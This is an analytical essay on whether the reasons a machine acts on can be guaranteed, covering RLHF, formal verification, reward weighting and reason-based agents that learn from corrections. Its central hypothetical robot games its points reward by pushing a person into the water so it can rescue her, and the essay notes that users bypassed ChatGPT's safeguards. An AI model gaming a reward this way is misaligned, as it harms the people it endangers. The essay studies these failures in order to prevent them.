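# Can the reasons that an ethical machine has learned be guaranteed?

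## What a guarantee about reasons would have to say

Machine ethics studies how artificial agents can act ethically. Some of these agents follow moral rules that programmers write in advance. Others, including the language models behind today's chatbots, learn from people's judgments. A person judges what the machine did, and a training procedure adjusts the machine so that it does more of what the person approved. But the machine may learn to perform an action for a different reason than the one for which the person approved it. Nobody notices the difference while both reasons lead to the same action. When circumstances change, the machine can go wrong in a way that nobody could have predicted from its past behavior. Engineers who want to rule this out need a way to prove or test which reason the machine has learned, and before that they need an account of what a machine's reason is.

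### Two robots at a bridge

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz et al., 2024) describes a small simulated world in which the gap is easy to see. The world is a grid with solid ground in the north and south, water everywhere else, and one narrow bridge between the shores. A delivery robot starts in the north and must carry a package to a field in the south as fast as possible. People wander aimlessly and sometimes fall off the bridge. If the robot moves onto a bridge field where someone is standing, it pushes them into the nearest water. Anyone in the water drowns after a certain time unless rescued. The robot can step in four directions, stand still, or pull a person out of the water in a neighbouring field.

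Two kinds of robot could work in this world. The rule robot checks at every step whether anyone is drowning and, if so, goes to them first. If someone is standing on the bridge, it waits. The points robot has no such rules. Its designers award points for every delivery and every rescue and deduct points for lost time, and the robot takes the course of action that it predicts will earn the highest total. If a man falls off the bridge, both robots pull him out, the rule robot because he is drowning and the points robot because a rescue earns points. As long as people fall in only by accident and the bridge is clear when the robots reach it, the two can behave identically.

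The two robots act differently when a woman stops on the bridge. Suppose a rescue earns 10 points, each time step loses 1, and she needs four steps to get across. The rule robot waits. The points robot would lose 4 points by waiting, whereas walking into her and then pulling her out takes one extra step and earns 10, for a net gain of 9. So it pushes her in, and if she wanders back onto the bridge, it can gain another 9 points the same way. A designer can deduct points for pushing. That fixes this case, but the robot still gains points when a person ends up in the water some other way, such as through a gate left open.

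The word "reason" can mean three things here. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. For example, the fact that a man is drowning counts in favour of pulling him out, whether or not any robot detects it. An operative reason is the consideration, good or bad, that produced the machine's action. A stated reason is the justification the machine gives in words or symbols.

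Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. Sandis, in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, separates the reasons why we act from the reasons for which we act. If he oversleeps and misses a lecture, oversleeping explains his absence, but it is not a reason for which he stayed away. If he keeps oversleeping and sees a doctor about it, oversleeping is a reason for which he acts. The distinction matters for machines that learn. Points that a training procedure awarded last year may explain why a robot now rescues swimmers, but they are its operative reason only if a prediction of points still drives the choice.

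An agent's stated reasons can also differ from its operative reasons, and it can have either without the other. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines a person who cannot speak and who helps others out of sympathy, or by a refined habit of imitation, without grasping the reason in propositional terms. Such a person still responds to moral reasons. A machine might likewise respond to moral reasons without stating any, and a fluent machine might give excellent reasons that had nothing to do with its choice.

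The reasons an agent has can also differ from the reasons there are. Suppose a robot has learned to wait when someone is on the bridge but has learned nothing about drowning. A woman is on the bridge, and a man is drowning beside the northern shore, within the robot's easy reach. The robot stands still. In Baum and colleagues' terms, this action has an internal justification, because the robot's reasons support waiting. It lacks an external justification, because the facts also gave the robot reason to rescue the man, and it could have done both. Ideally, an agent has all the relevant reasons, and then the two justifications coincide.

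### Four claims that people might want guaranteed

A promise that a machine "acts for the right reasons" could mean any of four things. Faithfulness means that the stated reason produced the action. Conformity means that the reason the machine acted on is the one its teachers meant to teach. Soundness means that this reason is a good one, and stability means that the machine will still act on it in new situations. Five variants of the bridge robot show how independent these claims are.

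| Robot | Faithfulness | Conformity | Soundness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its teachers wanted it to care about drowning. It rescues for points, and its log gives the points as the reason. | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| It rescues people because they are drowning, as its teachers intended. Its log prints "company policy" after every stop. | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Its owner taught it to rescue the firm's employees because they are employees. It does so, and its log gives that reason. | holds | holds | fails | holds |
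| Its owner tried to teach the same thing, but every swimmer in training was an employee. It learned to rescue anyone who is drowning, and its log gives that reason. | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| It rescues people because they are drowning, as taught, and its log gives that reason. A delivery bonus far larger than any in training outweighs the drowning, and it walks on. | holds | holds | holds | fails |

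Anyone who reads the points robot's accurate log finds out what is wrong with the robot, so faithfulness has value even when the reason is bad. Stability has no such value of its own, because a bad reason that operates in every situation does harm in all of them.

The four claims also need different evidence. Faithfulness requires evidence about causes inside the machine. Conformity also requires a record of what the teachers had in mind, which they may never have written down or agreed on. Stability concerns situations that have not occurred, so somebody has to specify which ones count. Inspecting the machine cannot settle soundness, because whether employment is a good reason to save one person rather than another is an ethical question. Baum and colleagues face this problem in a harder version of the bridge case, where a person standing on the bridge blocks the robot's path to someone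 who is drowning. They set aside what would be morally right in that case and ask that the robot's choice rest on good normative reasons. This is a more modest demand, but someone still has to judge which reasons are good.

### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee consists of a claim, a set of assumptions, a method for establishing the claim, and the degree of certainty that method gives. "The robot never pushes anyone off the bridge" is only the claim. How far we can rely on it depends on the other three parts, which differ greatly between a proof, a statistical bound and a set of test results.

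The model for proof is the research programme that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines and defends. A guaranteed safe system, as the paper defines it, comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the strongest case, the certificate is a formal proof that covers all inputs. The definition also allows a bound on the probability of a violation, or a proof that the system converges towards compliance as data or computing power grows. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this work among its research areas as "guaranteed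 safety by design".

The bridge world is small enough to show how a proof would go. The rules of the grid are the world model, and the specification is that the robot never enters an occupied bridge field. A verifier can run through every arrangement of robot and people and check the robot's next move in each. Nobody has to predict where the people will go. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list a set of possible behaviours for each human and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. If the check succeeds, it is certain that no arrangement of the grid leads to a push. That certainty does not extend to a real bridge, where there may be fog and the robot's camera may mistake an occupied field for an empty one.

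A simple formula in the same paper indicates how well a guarantee proved in the model holds in the real world. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at one in a thousand, the bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000. The real-world guarantee is therefore only probabilistic, and rather weak over long periods, although engineers can strengthen it by making the model more accurate.

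Testing alone can also give a bound on the failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles with no intervention from its test driver, from which we may conclude that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But if failures are independent and the true rate is exactly one in a million miles, a car still has a 37% chance of covering the million miles without one. Excluding that rate at the usual 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. The inference also assumes that the roads stay the same, but human drivers could start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

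Much of the testing of current AI models does not yield even this kind of number. In red-teaming, developers and outside experts look for inputs that make a model misbehave, and fix what they find. A long search that finds nothing is evidence, but it cannot establish a failure rate, because the inputs were not drawn at random from the situations in which people will use the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which testers examined for several months and whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release. They conclude that tests alone cannot give high assurance, especially where adversaries look for weaknesses or where the system can tell a test from real use. That seems right, but it is less clear whether proofs will do better, since their proposal needs world models that are accurate enough in open-ended settings. They reply that every safety method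 relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

A further difficulty is that the guaranteed safe approach can certify an AI system without establishing the reasons it acts on. The certificate holds even if the system remains uninterpretable, which proponents present as a strength, and for outcomes it is one. Suppose a shield, a filter that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, is added to the points robot and blocks every step onto an occupied bridge field. The points robot then passes the same verification as the rule robot. But it would still gain from people being in the water, and it will take any route to that gain that the specification does not cover. A guarantee about outcomes extends only as far as its world model and specification. Beyond that, the robot's behaviour depends on its operative reason.

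A specification could include the reason, as in "rescues people because they are drowning", but it would be difficult to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with a chatbot that must never give advice which it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this requires a reliable way of extracting beliefs from the system, which is difficult for black-box models. One way round this obstacle is to distil what a network has learned into program code that people can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* illustrates the limits of this idea with a physicist who can program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the image processing by which she recognises her mother. A priority rule for rescues seems similar to the steering algorithm, but recognising that someone in the water is in trouble, and not just swimming, seems closer to the image processing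 she could not program.

### How people train such a system

What we can guarantee about a machine's reasons depends partly on what it learned in training. The most common training method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. In RLHF, the reward comes indirectly from people, through the following steps.

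1. Developers start with a model that can already produce fluent text, and have it write two or more answers to the same request.
2. A person reads the answers and picks the better one. Many people do this for many requests.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It assigns each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until the preferred answers tend to come out higher.
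4. The language model then goes through reinforcement learning with the reward model's score as its reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

In its basic form the method records which answer won and leaves out why. A person who watches two clips of the bridge robot and prefers the one with the rescue contributes a single choice, and that choice fits the rule robot and the points robot equally well. (What follows from this mathematically is a matter for the theory of preference learning.)

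A second method is Constitutional AI, which the developer Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles in ordinary language. The model drafts an answer, critiques the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Later, a model rather than a person uses the principles to pick the better of two answers, and these choices train the reward model. The intended reasons are now written down, which helps anyone checking whether the model conforms to them. But a neural network interprets the principles, and Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object that this reasoning is a black box with no transparent mechanism of justification.

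Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety from level 0, no specification at all, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. Level 1 is judgement by a pool of people who go by their intuitions and preferences, and level 2 is a natural-language specification interpreted by a black-box AI system. These correspond to the two most familiar ways of teaching values to language models. They rank low because they would give a verifier little to check a model against, regardless of how well the resulting models behave from day to day.

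The third method, so far much rarer, is to give corrections that carry a reason. A moral judge (a person, a group or a program) watches the agent and steps in when it violates an obligation. In the work of Jahn and colleagues, each correction states that the action was not permissible in this situation, gives the reason, and names the type of action that was expected instead. On the bridge it might read "walking on was not permissible, because a man was drowning; a rescue was expected". The agent adds the lesson to its reason theory, an explicit set of rules from facts to obligations, with an order that determines which rule takes priority in a conflict. Jahn and colleagues present their architecture as a contribution to the guaranteed safe programme that supplies ethical specifications people can read and contest.

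The effect of a correction depends on the system that receives it as well as on the correction's form. In the design of Baum and colleagues, the explicit rules generate a shield, so a rule that enters the reason theory has a definite effect on what the agent can do. If the sentence about the drowning man were instead given to an ordinary language model as one more piece of training text, nothing would ensure that the drowning became the model's operative reason.

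### The objection that machines have no reasons

All this assumes that a machine can have an operative reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) deny this in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, which is about weapons that choose targets without human direction. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, restates their argument before rejecting it: such weapons may one day make moral decisions as good as ours, but deploying them would still be wrong, because they cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. On this view, acting for a reason requires an attitude towards the consideration, something like a belief that it favours the action, and a computer has no such attitudes. Purves and colleagues allow that a large enough moral advantage in other respects could outweigh this objection.

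They also have a companion argument about moral judgement, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) lays out in two premises. The first is that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that one can reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles. The second is that moral judgement is not codifiable. For the second premise they rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that however carefully one drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Philosophical Disquisitions disputes the first premise, because machine learning lets a machine infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, so no programmer has to list them. This reply holds up well, since learning from examples is now the normal way to build such systems. But if nobody wrote the principles down, nobody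 can look up which ones the machine inferred, and a guarantee about reasons has to solve that problem.

Other critics grant that machines have no reasons and ask why that should matter. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that has no moral judgement and errs 5% of the time. It is hard to insist on using the soldier. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) goes further and argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who are merely likely to act for the right one. The points robot is an awkward case for that argument because, even if it has no attitudes, something in it still functions as a bad reason and leads it to send a woman into the water.

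Engineers need only a functional account of reasons, on which a machine has an operative reason when some internal state tracks a consideration and makes the difference to what the machine does. Gudmunsen argues that these functional states are intentional states, like beliefs and aims, and that many artificial systems already have them. Jahn and colleagues are more cautious and treat their agents "as if" they were moral agents, without claiming that they are. The choice between these views hardly matters for assurance, because either way an engineer can set the points for a rescue to zero, leave the man in the water, and see whether the robot still stops.

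The functional account requires more than a record of behaviour. Gudmunsen contrasts functionalism with behaviourism, which considers only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas functionalism also considers the internal state in between. The two robots show why assurance needs the functionalist version, since their behaviour can match in every situation that anyone has tried. However, the account does not answer Purves and colleagues on their own terms. Someone who believes that only a being with real moral attitudes may decide to kill will not change their mind on learning that a weapon's internal states track the right facts. Their objection is about who may make certain decisions, and it would stand even if engineers could predict the weapon perfectly.

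## Proofs about ethical rules written in advance

When designers write an agent's ethical rules, anyone can read those rules in the program. The designers still have to show that the program follows them in every situation, including combinations of events that nobody thought to test. Computer scientists have proved this for some small programs. No other kind of ethical agent has so strong a guarantee, and parts of it cover the agent's reasons as well as its behaviour.

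### Searching every possible run

The method is model checking, an exhaustive search through everything a program could do. The model checker runs the program until what happens next depends on the outside world, for instance on whether a sensor reports an obstacle. It picks one possibility and continues until the run ends or reaches a state it has already examined. Then it backtracks and tries the next possibility. Throughout the search, it checks a property that an engineer has written in formal logic, such as "the robot never enters an occupied bridge field". A run that breaks the property is a counterexample, which the engineer can study. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds in every run.

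The search can finish only if the number of states is finite and not too large, so engineers often check a simplified model that may differ from the real system. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), the model checker used in most of the work below, can check the agent's own program instead if it is written in one of certain programming languages. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) note in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the results then apply directly to the real program.

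AJPF is made for agents whose programs contain explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is an entry in a list, such as "the brakes have failed", and it may be false. Because the list is explicit, a property can refer to it, so an engineer can prove something about the considerations behind a choice.

### Three plans for an aircraft without brakes

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues tried out ETHAN, a programming language for ethical agents, on simulated unmanned aircraft. An aircraft normally follows plans that engineers have checked against the rules of the air. If it has no plan for a situation, or its plan does not work, a separate planner supplies new ones. Each new plan is labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate, which the designers have ranked by seriousness.

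In one scenario, the brakes fail while the aircraft is lining up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner produces three plans.

| Plan | Concerns it might violate, with rank (4 is the most serious) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) |
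| Turn right | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with people (3) |
| Continue straight on | collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent compares the most serious violation in each plan and turns left, because a violation ranked 2 is less serious than one ranked 3 or 4. It rejects continuing straight on, even though that plan violates only one concern. When plans tie on their most serious violation, the agent compares the less serious ones. For example, an aircraft low on fuel may have to choose between landing on an empty road and landing in a field with power lines. Both landings threaten critical infrastructure, but landing in the field also risks hitting objects, so the agent chooses the road.

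Dennis and colleagues ran the model checker on another scenario, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head-on and the standard right turn fails to avoid it. The planner again supplied three plans, and the checker let each of them succeed or fail, in every possible order. For each of the four concerns, the team proved that whenever the agent selects a plan violating that concern, all the other untried plans violate something at least as serious. The agent therefore never executes a plan it knows to be unethical unless every option is unethical, and then it takes the least bad. Each proof took under half a minute and covered 54 states.

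The four properties establish slightly less than this because they do not cover ties. An agent that landed among the power lines would satisfy properties of the same form, since the road also threatens infrastructure. Dennis and colleagues say that further similar properties can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

### What the aircraft knows

"Knows" is too strong a word here, because the aircraft has only beliefs, which may be false. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), a later article on the same system, claims only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) says that AJPF can check, for example, that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. A robot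 with a faulty position sensor could satisfy that property without reaching the goal.

For ETHAN, the critical beliefs are the labels on the plans. If the planner fails to detect the airport worker, it labels turning right only as damaging the aircraft itself. Turning right is then the best of the three plans, and the aircraft drives at the worker. Every property that the team proved would still be true. This could not happen by accident in the prototype, because the researchers wrote a stand-in planner for each scenario and entered the correct labels by hand. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) found that case studies across the field likewise either used very simple methods to turn sensor data into ethical information or had an oracle provide it. The designers of an early "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons openly assumed that the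 system could tell targets from non-targets.

The designers also have to get the ranking right. One code listing in the first ETHAN paper gives the ranks for the brake failure in reverse, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. This must be a misprint, since the agent in the paper turns left as it should. With the printed ranks, the agent would steer straight at the other aircraft. A model checker would catch the mistake if the engineer wrote the property from the intended order, but not if the engineer copied the order from the program.

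Even correctly entered rules may not do what their designers wanted. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. The principle allows an action to have bad side effects, but a bad effect must never be the means to a good one. The designers valued the residents' safety at +10 and having the lights on at −1, because lights use electricity. In the test case, there was a fire at night, and the residents needed the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on was therefore a bad effect that served as a means to a good one, so the principle forbade it and the house did not evacuate the residents.

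The program had applied the principle correctly, but the designers had not noticed what the principle implied. They could not agree on a fix, although Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a later consequence of the lights being on rather than a means to the escape. They conclude that having the people affected read and approve the rules is not enough. Designers should also check the system in scenarios where the right answer is clear, such as a fire at any time of day. Such checks would have caught this error, but they depend on somebody thinking of the scenario.

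### A robot that obeys Asimov

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues implement the approach on a physical robot. They concede that no proof can guarantee good outcomes in an unpredictable world, but claim to show that the robot's actions "are taken for the right reasons".

The robot shared a small arena with a second robot, which stood in for a human unaware that one of two objects was dangerous. About once a second, the first robot simulated its possible moves and compared the results using Isaac Asimov's laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. The team used these laws because they are simple and well known, and does not defend them as ethics. When the "human" headed for the dangerous object, the first robot abandoned its orders and moved into the other's path, at some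 risk to itself. The paper shows one representative trial for each setting.

For the proof, the team took the part of the program that chooses between moves and allowed each comparison to have any possible result. One property to be proved was that if the robot picks the move that takes it further from where a human ordered it to go, then the other move would have put the human in more danger. With two moves to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and the proof for each law took under a minute. With three moves, the team stopped the search after a week without a result. It finished only after they assumed that the comparisons are consistent, so that if one move is safer than a second and the second is safer than a third, the first is safer than the third. The model then had 1.7 million states, and each law took between 64 and 77 hours. The assumption is reasonable for distances in a room,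 but the method becomes impractical with only a few more options.

Bremner and colleagues use "the right reasons" to mean that the robot's choice follows from its code of ethics and the information it has. That information came from a simulation, which misjudged walking times in the trials, so the robot reached the "human" from the side. It still got there because it kept replanning. An earlier project shows that the gap between model and reality can be larger. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield modelled a robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. They proved that a person in danger never falls in if the robot has a safe path to them. They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person. Bremner and colleagues report that when the team used the same grid to calculate probabilities, the results were very different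 from those of earlier experiments with real robots.

### Rewards that make ethical behaviour optimal

Designers can also obtain a guarantee about behaviour without giving the agent any rules, by choosing its rewards. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, consider an agent with an individual objective, such as delivering packages, and an ethical objective. Each has its own reward, and training adds them into a single number:

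total reward = individual reward + *w* × ethical reward

A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and it is ethical-optimal if no other policy scores higher on the ethical objective. The theorem gives conditions under which some weight *w* makes every policy with the highest total reward ethical-optimal, and the paper gives an algorithm for computing *w*. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that the algorithm picks the smallest weight that works, to interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible.

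Such a weight should exist in a small, fully known world because there are only finitely many ways to assign one action to each state. Each assignment that is not ethical-optimal loses a definite amount of ethical reward and gains at most a definite amount of individual reward. If *w* is larger than the largest ratio of gain to loss, none of these assignments increases the total weighted reward. The points robot at the bridge gained 9 points by pushing the woman in and lost 4 by waiting for her, a difference of 13. If a push has an ethical reward of −1, any weight above 13 makes waiting the better choice.

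The guarantee covers only optimal policies, and real training often stops short of the optimum. At a weight of 13.1, pushing is worse than waiting by only a tenth of a point, so a robot that has learned almost perfectly might still push. The smallest weight leaves hardly any margin, but a designer can choose a larger one for safety. The algorithm also needs a full description of the environment, including the probability of each action's possible results. Such a description is available for a grid but not for a city.

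The theorem does not establish the robot's reason for acting. One robot might look up its action in a table that training produced, while another predicts the points again at every step. Both wait for the woman, and neither needs an internal state that represents the danger of drowning. Later work extends the method but has the same limit. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez extended it to groups of agents in 2023, and *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several values ranked by priority.

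### Formal Raising and systems that learn

Proofs about explicit rules do not carry over easily to systems that learn. Dennis and Fisher (2024) accept that formal verification of purely learned ethics may be beyond current methods, though existing techniques apply if a system stores the rules it learns as explicit symbols. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that checks before deployment are not enough for an agent that keeps learning, because it may adopt goals its designers did not foresee. She proposes that the agent also check itself while it runs and correct any problems it finds. These checks can catch unforeseen violations, but only of properties that someone has specified.

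*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes bringing formal checks into the whole development of an AI system. It builds on a proposal by Aydin and colleagues that language models should acquire values from the start of training. Designers write values as explicit properties with priorities, and a checking program compares candidate actions by the highest-priority property on which they differ. If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, lying violates truthfulness (priority 50) and telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), so the program ranks the lie higher without anyone having to write an exception for attackers. The program also reports when its properties cannot separate two actions, and developers could turn such cases into new training examples or ask a human teacher to decide.

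The comparison closely resembles the one in ETHAN. The proposal to use its results in training is new, but Drechsler and Plump have not yet tested it. They present a short C program that ranks actions whose ethical features they entered by hand, and they report no trained model. They acknowledge that a correct calculation can still give a bad result if an earlier step misclassifies manipulation as honest advice, and that verifying the internals of a language model is unrealistic at present. Even if the checker labelled every training example correctly, the proof would cover only the labels, not what a network learned from them.

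Drechsler and Plump's example also shows how easily a ranking can go wrong. Non-discrimination is a hard rule, while protection of life has only the highest priority. As written, the program therefore selects an action that endangers someone's life over one that discriminates. They present the ordering as an illustration, not as the correct ethics, but probably no one would choose this consequence deliberately.

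Other recent work they describe comes closer to real learned systems. Priya and Rao (2025) used automated theorem proving to check properties such as fairness in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and in systems that predict loan outcomes. But fairness is a property of a system's outputs across many people, and a system can be fair in this sense for many different reasons.

### Scoring the proofs

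None of these proofs bears on soundness. The smart home would have passed a check that it followed the principle of double effect, and the Asimov robot passed a check that it followed laws its designers do not endorse.

Explicit rules have a clear advantage over learned ones on conformity, because their text can be compared with what the designers meant. The comparison still takes work, and the example of the fire at night shows that experts can get it wrong even with only a handful of rules. The ethical-weight theorem shows that the agent behaves as the ethical reward requires, but not that it acts for the reason that led the designers to set that reward.

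Stability is very good within the situations the model covers. ETHAN's ordering of concerns cannot weaken over time, and no delivery bonus, however large, can override it. But its designers assumed they knew every context in advance and that the aircraft would be in only one at a time. A concern with no label also has no influence. The weight theorem is more fragile. If the woman on the bridge has a bad knee and needs eight steps to cross, waiting loses 8 points, and the weight has to exceed 17. A robot that maximises the total with a weight of 14 would push her in.

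The proofs do best on faithfulness. In ETHAN and in the Asimov robot, the belief that a plan endangers people helps determine the choice, and a log can record that same belief. Bremner and colleagues built such a log, which stores the robot's beliefs, the rule it applied and the result of each comparison. For the step from beliefs to action, the stated reason is therefore the reason the machine acted on. The log may not be faithful to where the beliefs came from. If a neural network supplies the label "people", and it has learned to recognise airport workers by their orange vests, the log will record that the aircraft avoided a person when it detected a vest.

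## Agents that learn explicit reasons from corrections

The designers of the aircraft and the smart home wrote every rule before their systems ran, so the rules covered only situations the designers had thought of. Baum and colleagues' robot starts with no moral rules and learns them from corrections. Each lesson becomes an explicit rule that people can read, so the robot keeps the main advantage of written rules. Whether it learns the reasons its teachers had in mind depends on how it turns corrections into rules and rules into movements.

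### From facts to an obligation

The robot reasons in a logic that the philosopher John Horty developed for reasons that can conflict. The basic unit is the default rule, which leads from a fact to an action and holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. The robot at the bridge needs two of them:

- the wait rule: if someone is on the bridge, wait
- the rescue rule: if someone is drowning, rescue them

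These rules form part of a default theory, written ⟨*W*, *D*, <⟩. *W* contains the facts of the situation, including which actions the robot cannot combine, and *D* contains the default rules. The symbol < is a priority order, where δ < δ′ means that rule δ′ takes priority over rule δ. The order can leave some pairs of rules unranked. In the hard version of the bridge case, a woman on the bridge blocks the only way to a drowning man, so *W* contains the facts that someone is on the bridge, that someone is drowning, and that the robot cannot both wait and rescue.

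Horty calls any set of rules that an agent might follow a scenario. Given a scenario *S*, a rule in *D* is

- *triggered* if *W*, together with the conclusions of the rules in *S*, implies its premise;
- *conflicted* if *W* and the conclusions of *S* imply that the rule's own conclusion is false;
- *defeated* if some triggered rule ranks above it, and the conclusion of that higher rule, together with *W*, implies that its conclusion is false;
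- *binding* if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is proper if it consists of exactly the rules that are binding in it, that is, if *S* = Binding(*S*). An ideal reasoner who follows a proper scenario has no grounds for dropping any of its rules or adding another.

Suppose the robot has learned both rules but no priority between them. If it follows only the wait rule, the rescue rule is conflicted, because waiting rules out a rescue. The wait rule is then the only binding rule, so the scenario containing it alone is proper. The scenario containing only the rescue rule is proper for the same reason. Horty offers two ways of drawing obligations from several proper scenarios. The stricter one says that an agent ought to do only what all of them support, and here the two scenarios support no common obligation. Baum and colleagues choose the more permissive one, which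 requires the support of only one proper scenario. Their robot picks a scenario at random and fulfils every obligation in it.

The robot then has to translate its obligation into a move. A move conforms to an obligation if it is the first step of a movement sequence that would fulfil that obligation. In the hard case, only a step south, onto the bridge, begins the rescue. The wait rule allows every other move, including standing still. The robot detects that it cannot meet both obligations because no move conforms to both. If it picks the wait rule, its shield removes the step south, and the robot chooses among the remaining moves by the points it expects to earn.

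### One correction at the bridge

Suppose the robot picks the wait rule and stands still while the man drowns. A moral judge who objects sends the robot the obligation it violated (rescue) and the reason for that obligation (someone is drowning). The robot has a record of *S*\*, the scenario it was following, and updates its theory in two steps.

1. It adds the rule "reason → obligation" to *D*, unless the rule is already there.
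2. It ranks this rule above every rule in *S*\*.

In this case, the robot already has the rescue rule, so the correction only ranks it above the wait rule, which the robot had been following. The table shows which rules are binding in each of the four possible scenarios, before and after the correction.

| Scenario | Binding before the correction | Binding after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| no rules | wait, rescue | rescue |
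| wait | wait (proper) | none |
| rescue | rescue (proper) | rescue (proper) |
| wait, rescue | none | none |

In the last row, following both rules contradicts *W*. A contradiction implies everything, including that each rule's conclusion is false, so both rules are conflicted. After the correction, the rescue rule defeats the wait rule, and only one proper scenario remains. The robot now goes to the drowning man every time, even if it has to push the woman off the bridge to reach him. Baum and colleagues use this priority as their example.

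A new robot learns its first rules in the same way. If it walks past a drowning man, the correction gives it the rescue rule. It was not following any rule at the time, so it has no rule to rank the new one above.

The wait rule stays in the theory after its defeat, and the robot can report that the woman on the bridge counted for something. Many philosophers likewise think that a defeated reason still counts. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, give the example of someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child. The promise still counts, which explains why the rescuer feels a need to apologise. Knoks and Slavkovik object that a single moral reward function allows only one kind of moral reason, because it turns every consideration into a number that can be added to the others. They recommend welcoming designs that promise to justify overall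 verdicts by the reasons that contributed to them, and the bridge robot is such a design.

### Priorities that nobody taught

The update rule can produce a contradictory ranking when two judges disagree. Suppose that after the correction above, another judge sees the robot push the woman and tells the robot it should have waited because someone was on the bridge. The robot was following the rescue rule, so it now ranks the wait rule above the rescue rule. The earlier correction ranked them the other way, so each rule now ranks above the other.

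Horty's definitions require an order without such cycles. If we apply them anyway, each rule defeats the other, and the only proper scenario is the empty one. The robot therefore concludes that it has no obligations. Its shield removes no moves, and the robot is free to push the woman off the bridge to deliver its package. Further corrections do not help. An update ranks a rule above the rules the robot is following, and this robot is following none. Updates also never delete a priority, so the cycle remains. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research. For their first implementation, they planned an automated judge that gives only consistent corrections.

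Even with a consistent judge, the robot can learn the wrong priority between two rules. Suppose it is waiting for a woman to cross, as the wait rule requires, and a gate to the water is open beside it. The judge tells the robot that it should have closed the gate because the gate was open. The robot could have done this while it waited, so the two duties did not conflict. But because it was following the wait rule at the time, the update ranks the new gate rule above the wait rule. Later, the open gate is on the far side of the bridge and a woman is standing in the way. The duties now conflict, so the robot follows the gate rule and pushes her into the water to close the gate.

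The judge never taught the robot that gates matter more than people. When the judge objects, the robot ranks the wait rule above the gate rule but keeps the old priority. This creates the same kind of cycle as before, although this judge has never said anything inconsistent.

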